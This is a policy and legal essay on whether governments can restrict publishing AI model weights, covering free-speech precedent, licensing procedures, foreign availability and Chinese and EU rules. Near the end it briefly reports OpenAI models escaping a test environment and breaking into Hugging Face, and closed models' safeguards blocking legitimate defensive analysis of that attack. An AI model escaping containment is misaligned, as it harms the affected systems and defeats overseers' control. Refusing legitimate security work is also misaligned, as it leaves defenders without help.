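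The first model is a **large general model** with 500 billion parameters. Training it on 40 trillion word fragments took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It learned biology from ordinary papers and textbooks, and it is much better than any public model at helping people work with dangerous viruses.

The second is a **small viral-genome model** with 1 billion parameters. It was trained on 200 billion letters of DNA and RNA, using 1.2 × 10^21 operations. The training data included unpublished measurements of how mutations affect the spread of human viruses, and the model predicts these effects better than any public tool.

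The third model is a copy of a public genome model the size of Evo 2, **fine-tuned** on ordinary virus sequences from a public database. The copy passes the enhancement test, but better tools are already public.

| Model | Worth restricting? | Compute rule | Capability rule | Data rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Yes | Covered correctly | Covered correctly | Missed |
| Small viral-genome model | Yes | Missed | Covered correctly, if a suitable test exists | Covered correctly |
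| Fine-tuned copy | No | Covered wrongly | Covered wrongly | Left alone correctly |

The compute rule classifies only the general model correctly, and would have missed it too if the developer had used as little compute as GPT-5 is estimated to have used. Counting only the new training would correct the error on the fine-tuned copy, but would also let a developer avoid the rule by building on somebody else's model. The capability rule does best, with one error that a marginal-risk test would correct, but the rule depends on genome-model tests that are still at an early stage. The data rule misses the general model because no restricted dataset was involved.

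A regulator could therefore use compute and data to decide which models to test, and restrict publication only on the basis of the test results and a comparison with public models. NTIA likewise saw measures such as compute as a first step for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. The initial selection can be fairly broad if testing is quick and cheap, but making a university group wait six months for a result would in effect restrict publication. Most developers of biological tools would also be new to such testing. Developers reported a risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities before release for only about 3% of the models in Epoch AI's database, and most of those are leading language models.

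## Earlier attempts to control publication, and free speech

A developer who has to send a model for testing and wait for permission to publish it is in effect applying for a license to publish. Governments have required such licenses under export law before, for encryption software, gun designs and a paper on bird flu. The people who wanted to publish went to court in all three cases, but none ended with a final ruling on whether export officials may demand a license first.

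### Encryption code

In the early 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export license even for the paper. The department dropped its claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

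President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department while the case was under way, so Bernstein ended up challenging the EAR. The regulations were stricter for encryption than for other software. The exclusion for published software did not apply to encryption, and posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the site kept foreigners out. Yet anyone could send the same code abroad in a printed book without a license.

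A Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so the First Amendment protects it as speech. The government argued that it was only regulating what the code could make a computer do. The majority replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function.

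They then rejected the licensing rules because of how the rules worked. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. The applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal.

The dissenting judge thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages, not discuss the code, and he compared the code to a building tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck them down for everyone. The majority limited its ruling to source code and did not decide whether the First Amendment covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly.

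The opinion in this case, which people often cite as establishing that code is speech, was in force for less than five months. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, Commerce relaxed the rules in the Federal Register (2000) to let people export unrestricted encryption source code without prior review, and the case went back to the trial court. McCullagh (2003) reported that the judge dismissed it after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules.

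Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case that produced a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a license for an electronic version if it contained the controlled programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether national security justified the restrictions.

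Commerce kept controlling published encryption software in compiled form for another eleven years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) then removed it from the EAR on the grounds that anyone could already download it.

### Gun design files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files that let people print a working plastic pistol at home. In May 2013 the State Department wrote that the files might be subject to export controls. The company took them down and asked for a decision. It complained that its requests went unanswered or faced long delays, according to a summary of *Defense Distributed v. United States* (Western District of Texas, 2015). It sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it publish while the case continued.

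The trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in *Defense Distributed v. United States* (2016) that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest in its constitutional rights at that stage. The court did not decide whether the company was likely to win. It reasoned that files published now would stay online more or less forever even if the company later lost, while waiting would only delay publication if it won. The same reasoning would favor the government in a dispute over model weights. A dissenting judge objected that the majority had accepted a mere assertion of a security interest.

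The State Department agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the company publish its gun files. Several states sued to stop this. In 2020 most such files came under the Commerce Department, which wrote the exception for gun files that is still in the EAR.

The ruling that matters most for model weights concerned a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers digital instructions for printing a gun. The Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed's files ranged from printer-ready instructions to plain text about gun laws. The company lost because it had described them too vaguely for the court to tell which were expressive, and had declined a chance to add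 detail.

In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that federal appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). If the New Jersey ruling stands, a developer who challenges a control on weights will need evidence that people use weights to communicate. Bernstein had submitted statements from many cryptographers and programmers about how they used source code.

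### The bird flu paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They submitted a paper on the work to *Science*. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out details that could help someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, and the board reversed it in March 2012 after reviewing a revised version of the paper.

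The Dutch government had stronger power over publication. The European Union's export rules covered technology related to dangerous pathogens, and Dutch officials decided that sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, was an export that required a license. Fouchier threatened to publish without one, but then applied under protest, received the license within days, and published the paper that June.

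Erasmus challenged the requirement anyway. The EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the researchers thought their paper qualified. In September 2013 a Dutch district court disagreed, partly because the study had a practical aim and partly because it had combined known methods to produce something new. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment, but on procedural grounds, holding that Erasmus had no remaining legal interest in the dispute because it had received the license.

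The license barely delayed Fouchier, so the procedure probably did little damage in his case. But the lower court's reasoning would be a problem for developers of biological models. Most of them work toward a practical use, such as designing a drug, and most combine public data and known methods to make something new. A research exemption that excluded all such work would not protect much of the field.

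### Whether weights are speech

American courts have not decided whether weights are speech. Some commenters told NTIA in 2024 that the First Amendment protects sharing them, as some courts have held for open-source software. Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

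That description fits most downloads. Nobody can find out what a model contains by reading 40 billion numbers, and nearly everyone who downloads the file wants to run it. In this respect, weights are more like object code, whose protection the judges in Bernstein's case left undecided. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still describes a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. This makes sense if a release also includes things that are clearly speech, such as code and a scientific paper.

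An essay in Lawfare makes the opposing argument that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech themselves because they are models of human expression, though it acknowledges that this is contestable. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) focuses instead on what the models produce. It argues that Americans have a right to receive information regardless of its source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

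Barthold's argument is stronger for chatbots than for biological design tools, which output DNA sequences. It is also stronger against banning a model than against controlling its weights, because with only the weights controlled, people could still use the model through a service if the developer offered one.

Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that a chatbot's answers are not protected speech. He sees no protected speaker, because developers design these systems to produce ideas that neither they nor the user thought of or endorsed. But he thinks the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also accepts that weights may have some First Amendment protection.

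An intermediate position like this seems the most likely to succeed in court. The Evo 2 team published the model's weights with a scientific article so that others could check and extend the work, and researchers study weights to learn how models function. Because these uses are expressive, a court could hardly call all weights purely functional. A judge could then follow the court's suggestion in Junger's case and accept that the First Amendment applies, but consider the model's dangerous functions when deciding whether the restriction is justified.

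### How strictly a court would review a control

If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends largely on which test the court uses. Strict scrutiny generally applies when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that laws rarely survive this test. Intermediate scrutiny applies to many rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Under this test, the government needs an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. If weights are not speech, the government usually needs only a rational reason for the restriction.

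A control on a chatbot that gives good advice about viruses could face strict scrutiny, because the government would be objecting to the content of the answers. The government would have a better case for intermediate scrutiny if it controlled a genome model, because it could argue that it was regulating a design tool. Officials could also apply the same rule to every model that passes a laboratory automation test, regardless of the content of its output. But a court might still consider that rule content-based if the automation consisted mainly of written instructions.

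The Supreme Court has recently deferred to the government on national security. In January 2025 it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, nevertheless concludes that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

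Others doubt that free speech will be much of an obstacle. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* suggests that the First Amendment may not block even burdensome AI regulation, because some justices seemed to question whether AI is simply an extension of its user's will. They did so in a case about how social media companies moderate posts, and they did not rule on AI, so this is weak evidence.

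Even intermediate scrutiny would require better evidence than the government has needed so far. In Junger's case, the judges wrote that the government must show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. The government would have trouble meeting the second requirement for a control on one open model if four others had nearly the same biology scores, as in Reflection AI's comparison. It would have a much better chance with a control on a viral-genome model that had no public equivalent. The marginal-risk test that NTIA proposed as good policy is therefore also close to what a court might require.

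### Permission before publication

Courts are also especially suspicious of license requirements and other prior restraints on speech, because they silence speakers before anyone has proved that the speech is harmful or illegal. The Ninth Circuit explained that licensing also encourages people to censor themselves and makes it easier for officials to hide abuses. In Bernstein's case, there was evidence that software vendors avoided publicly criticizing the export rules because they depended on the officials who administered those rules.

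AI companies could easily end up in the same position. According to the digital rights group EFF, the government has repeatedly singled out one AI company, Anthropic, for arbitrary rules and sanctions. The administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist before the June order, but a court temporarily blocked those sanctions. Developers who watched this dispute might reasonably hesitate to criticize an agency that is deciding whether they can publish a model.

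The government can stop publication on national security grounds only in very narrow circumstances. In the 1971 case about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, two justices wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country before it could be blocked. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

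A dangerous biological model would meet part of this standard, because nobody can recall published weights. It would be harder to show that the damage was direct and immediate, since someone would first have to download the model, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. This exception is therefore a poor basis for a general licensing system.

### Licensing with speech protections

Courts allow some licensing of speech if the procedure limits the officials who run it. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state law that required cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. The Court held that the board could delay a film only for a short, fixed period, that a court had to review the decision quickly, and that the board, not the cinema, had to go to court and prove that it could ban the film.

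It is disputed whether the government must always be the one to sue. In 1990 three justices thought it did not have to when the applicant had a strong incentive to go to court. Requiring the government to sue matters more for small developers, because a university group might give up on publishing after a refusal, while a large AI company might well sue.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime for weights should have First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because Congress or an agency would have to write the rules long before the courts settled the question. The protections would give the regime a chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights were speech, and would give developers a fairer procedure even if it decided they were not. The Center for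 American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

Existing export procedures would not meet the *Freedman* requirements. The EAR still allow officials to refer an application to the president after 90 days, and export law sharply limits lawsuits against licensing decisions. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not meet them either, since it had no end date or published standard.

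The procedure below shows how the safeguards could work for weights. Its deadlines are based on a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving officials 14 days to go to court and 60 days to get a decision.

1. The agency publishes narrow criteria in advance, such as a score on a named test of work with dangerous viruses. A developer whose model falls outside them can publish without asking.
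2. A developer whose model may meet the criteria submits the weights and its own test results. The agency has 14 days to test the model and compare it with public ones. If the agency does nothing by then, the developer may publish.
3. If the agency objects, it must give written reasons and ask a federal court for an order within the same 14 days.
4. The court decides within 60 days. The agency has to prove that the model meets the criteria, that public models don't offer the same ability, and that a less restrictive measure would not be enough. The judge can hear dangerous technical details in private.
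5. Any order expires after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the agency proves its case again. The court publishes its decision with the dangerous details removed.

Suppose a university group wants to publish the small viral-genome model from the earlier example, trained on unpublished data about how human viruses spread. The agency would have two weeks to show that the model predicted the effects of mutations much better than public tools. If a judge agreed, the group could still publish its paper and perhaps share the weights with approved laboratories. If the agency's only evidence was that the model had been trained on virus data, the group would probably win.

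The biggest weakness of this procedure is the default in the second step. If an agency misses its deadline and a developer publishes dangerous weights, a court can't undo the release, whereas it can still stop later screenings of a film shown after a film board missed its deadline. Fourteen days is enough to run written tests, but not a laboratory trial. The agency could ask the court for an extension in exceptional cases, though frequent extensions would undermine the deadline.

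Only models that met the criteria and drew an objection would wait 74 days. A developer could consider that too long, since open models reach the level of closed ones in about three months, but the alternative for those models might be an is-informed letter, which has no deadline.

### Withheld findings in cryptography

Governments can also ask researchers to limit what they publish. In the early 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US ones, persuaded many American cryptographers to send it their papers for review before publication. Participation was voluntary, and researchers could ignore the agency's advice.

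A similar situation arose in December 2026. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

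The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Banks, governments and software companies need time to replace the affected algorithms, which is a good reason for temporary secrecy. But an NSA request for secrecy has none of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires of a license. The agency does not have to set an end date or convince a judge, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting the public or preserving a way to read foreign messages.

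The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. It is hard to say whether a request to an AI company is persuasion or coercion. Anthropic and OpenAI approached the government themselves, which suggests they were at least partly willing, but the June order had given Anthropic reason to take government requests seriously.

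The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their own findings private, but they cannot stop a developer elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses or publishing the weights of a model that can find them.

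## Other governments' rules and models published abroad

A US license requirement for publishing weights would not have applied to Kimi K3. Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced the model on July 16, 2026, and posted its weights eleven days later, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a control that binds only developers under US law could burden American companies and universities while the most capable open models stay online. Whether the control would still be worthwhile depends on which models people can get elsewhere and how soon.

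### Foreign availability

Export lawyers call this problem foreign availability. The EAR still includes procedures for BIS to examine whether buyers in a country can get a comparable item from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. In 2015, BIS found that Chinese chip factories could already buy comparable plasma etching machines at home, and the United States lifted its restriction on selling them to China.

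The statute that ECRA replaced generally required officials to drop a national security control after finding that the item was available abroad, unless the president objected. In ECRA, Congress stated only that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective, and left officials free to impose them.

The old test of quantity and comparable quality doesn't suit model weights well. Quantity hardly matters because one published file can supply the whole world, whereas a foreign factory can make only a limited number of etching machines. Comparable quality is much harder to judge because two models with similar average scores can differ on the one ability that worries officials.

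An export control achieves very little when an equivalent model is already public. If Commerce had stopped Reflection AI from publishing Beam in November, anyone could have downloaded Kimi K3 instead, which did almost as well on the pathogen test. The control would have blocked an American company's release and might have left users with Kimi K3, which refuses far fewer dangerous requests than Beam.

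The case for a control is much stronger when no equivalent model is available abroad. A viral-genome model trained on unpublished measurements might have no foreign rival for years, since a rival developer would need similar data. Officials would have to guess how long that lead would last, and a foreign laboratory could shorten it without warning by doing the same experiments.

A foreign rival often exists but is behind. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute found in July that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, depending on the ability measured. By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. These figures compare open models with closed American ones, so they roughly indicate how much time a control would gain if a company like OpenAI wanted to publish its best model. A control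 on an open model that is already behind Moonshot's would gain no time.

A three-month delay helps more in some fields than in others. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in that time. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that defending against a pandemic virus would take years even in the best case, so three months would not give vaccine makers enough time to prepare. Fewer people would still have the model during those months, but that benefit is small if the danger then continues indefinitely.

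### Restricting exports and restricting use at home

Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether Americans should use Chinese models, which is a separate question from whether American developers may publish their own. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the proposal to apply export controls to what US companies import "puzzling."

The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. Yet according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, listing Chinese developers would effectively cut off US access to their models without a license. Z.AI is already on the list, but the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have both integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A listing may still deter cautious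 customers, and it makes American chips harder for the developer to obtain.

Commerce's information and communications technology and services program is better suited to restricting use at home. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars. A similar rule could stop US companies from hosting particular Chinese models. According to Sharma, though, every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing. For example, a defense bill required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

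| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on someone abroad who wants Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| US control on publishing weights | Developers under US law | None |
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Anyone sending Moonshot items subject to the EAR | None for K3, but it could slow later models |
| Ban on hosting or using the model in the United States | US companies | Little, while copies remain elsewhere |
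| Ban on government purchases | Federal agencies and contractors | None |
| Chinese license requirement before release | Moonshot | Could have prevented the download |

Restrictions at home address some problems. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A defense contractor has good reason to avoid such a model. But these restrictions do almost nothing to prevent the use of models for biological weapons because, as Amodei argues, legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

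### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several developers to the Entity List and drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reports that officials who opposed new regulation stopped all these efforts.

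Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price, revived the idea. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of American ones through large-scale distillation. He said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 in particular. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when such copying amounted to theft. Both men left room for open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

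Moonshot denied the accusation, part of which is hard to believe. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which left very little time to collect answers and train on them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from the timing that distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and had no obvious reason to defend Moonshot, also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. Moonshot may have distilled earlier American models, and Kratsios said it had built an internal platform for distillation. This charge is more plausible, but it would explain less of Kimi K3's success.

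Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta responded in late July with an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open models. The first version had 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the signatories also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies as favoring closer scrutiny.

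Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition, but disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

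Amodei's opponents suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. The source did not say which laboratories had made the proposals, so the claim doesn't directly contradict Amodei.

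Amodei's testing proposal would affect open models more than his general support for them would. If evaluators remove a model's safeguards before testing it, as they should, a very capable open model might fail where a closed model with the same abilities passes. The test would then effectively ban the open model's publication. That may be the right result for a model that could help people start a pandemic, but supporters of mandatory testing should admit the possibility. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would therefore need China's agreement.

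The administration retreated after the industry's campaign. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had spent weeks debating how far to intervene. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They decided to focus for now on making American models more competitive. The Times relied mostly on unnamed officials, but its list of options is close to the one Axios reported earlier.

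Some Republicans in Congress wanted the government to do more. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to Lutnick on July 29 to propose that it bar all federal contractors from using Chinese models and support an American open ecosystem. In September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

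### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, use Chinese models. They found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American models, and that much of the use is hard to track. That difficulty is a reason to be cautious about Cotton's figure, taken from another report, that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models.

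The chairmen compared the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend about $5 billion to remove. They also described a more immediate danger from cyberattacks. In September an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete software exploits by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says anyone can strip the Z.AI model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing power. The chairmen also cited public reports that a hacker who breached several South Korean banks that autumn had used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

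Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing them systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. A purchasing ban would not have protected the Korean banks. The American alternative would make a US control on publication more relevant, because a model good enough to replace China's best would have many of the same dangerous abilities and would be subject to US law.

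### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese developer before it uploads a model, which Washington cannot do. In July Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered both open and closed models, according to Fortune (2026).

On October 16 the ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies are barred from exporting or need a license to export. The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Installing such a model on a customer's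 machines abroad would count as an export, except for lightweight versions that run on a personal device.

The thresholds for general models are high. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gives as examples in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters, and performance among the world's top ten. BIS used the same compute threshold in 4E091. The Chinese draft would also prohibit exports of models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls core data.

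The draft would treat open models favorably. It leaves out technology that is already public, so it would not apply to the Kimi K3 weights. Developers would need a license for future open releases of restricted models, but the ministry would grant it automatically, almost as soon as they applied. The ministry explained this in answers to reporters, which Xinhua published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), and said the reason was to support open-source AI.

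Since October 16, exporters have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them, pending the final rules. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and then released models openly. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the CCTV-linked account as saying companies can continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

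This control is very permissive, but it gives Chinese officials a routine step before publication, which American officials lack. They could make the control restrictive by ending automatic approval for some models, without designing a new system. They might also decide that a model with very strong hacking abilities falls under the ban on malicious-code technology, for which no license is available. The draft would also prohibit exports of certain pathogen technology, though the ministry's answers do not mention AI models for biology.

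Cutting off new releases could badly damage the global competitiveness of Chinese models, as Trivium China (2026) notes. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* adds that limits would weaken China's offer of open models as a development tool for lower-income countries. But a powerful open model could also help foreign hackers attack China. The automatic license suggests that Beijing currently gives more weight to commercial and diplomatic interests than to this risk, though that could change quickly after a serious attack on a Chinese target.

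### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

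None of this is a commitment about publishing weights. An incident channel could still be useful if, for example, American testers found that a newly published Chinese model gave unusually good help with a dangerous virus. They could warn Beijing before the developer released a stronger version, though the warning would come too late to recall the first.

Further cooperation may be easiest on biology. Jack Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that both countries have an interest in shared norms because neither would be safe from a pathogen made with an open model. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible. Both governments would have to give something up, however. Washington could hardly ask Beijing to hold back dangerous weights while American developers remained free to publish theirs, so a US control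 might have some value in bargaining even if it had little direct effect.

### The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments usually deal with foreign availability by agreeing on the same controls. The Australia Group, an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union, does this for chemical and biological weapons. It was founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Members agree on common control lists by consensus, and each then puts them into its own law. BIS's 2021 controls on DNA assembly software came through this group.

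The Australia Group would be a natural place to propose a control on biological models, because its experts already judge which equipment and knowledge matter for weapons. But its lists exempt software "in the public domain", which probably includes published weights, as the publication exclusion in the EAR does. Members would have to agree to remove certain models from that exemption, and China, which is not a member, would not have to follow the new control.

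The Wassenaar Arrangement, also with 42 members, covers conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use technology. It has the same public-domain exemption and also works by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block changes. China is again not a member. Even friendly members can be slow to adopt agreed controls. In 2013 the members agreed to control certain hacking tools, but security researchers objected that the wording would cover their ordinary work, and the United States did not put a narrowed version into force until 2022.

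Smaller groups of countries can move faster. Since 2024 the United States and several allies have adopted similar controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for Wassenaar. Such a group could agree on a common test for biological models and a common procedure to follow before release. The agreement would cover many of the universities and companies that build biological design tools, and prevent a developer from avoiding the US rules by publishing from London or Paris. It would do much less to control general models as long as the leading ones came from China.

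### European and British law

The European Union's dual-use regulation applies the multilateral lists in all member states, and national authorities issue the licenses. Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. The lists exempt what is already in the public domain. An authority can also require a license for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for use in biological weapons, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU.

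European officials may have more room than BIS to act before a first upload. The Dutch license requirement for the bird flu paper suggests that a European authority could treat a listed model's weights as controlled until they became public, although the courts never settled whether that requirement was valid. No current control list entry is written for such models, so governments would first need to add one.

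The EU's AI Act instead regulates models placed on the European market, including those from foreign developers, and posting weights on a public download site can count as placing them there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figures. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

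Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. These powers are a serious threat to Mistral, a French company that publishes open models, and to any foreign company with customers in Europe. A developer with no European business could ignore the fine. The Act also does not seem to cover specialized biological models.

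### Unsupervised use and poorer countries

Opponents of restriction argue that it pushes people toward less supervised ways of using AI. If a well-known site removes a model, people can still get copies from obscure ones, where nobody posts warnings or corrected versions and somebody may have tampered with the file. Strict safeguards on closed models can have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

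The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It is weaker evidence against restricting publication, since no one supervises how an open model is used from the day its developer posts it. Someone who cannot download a particular model may find a worse copy elsewhere, especially if the model has already been released publicly. Before a release, they are more likely to use a hosted service, where the provider can notice misuse.

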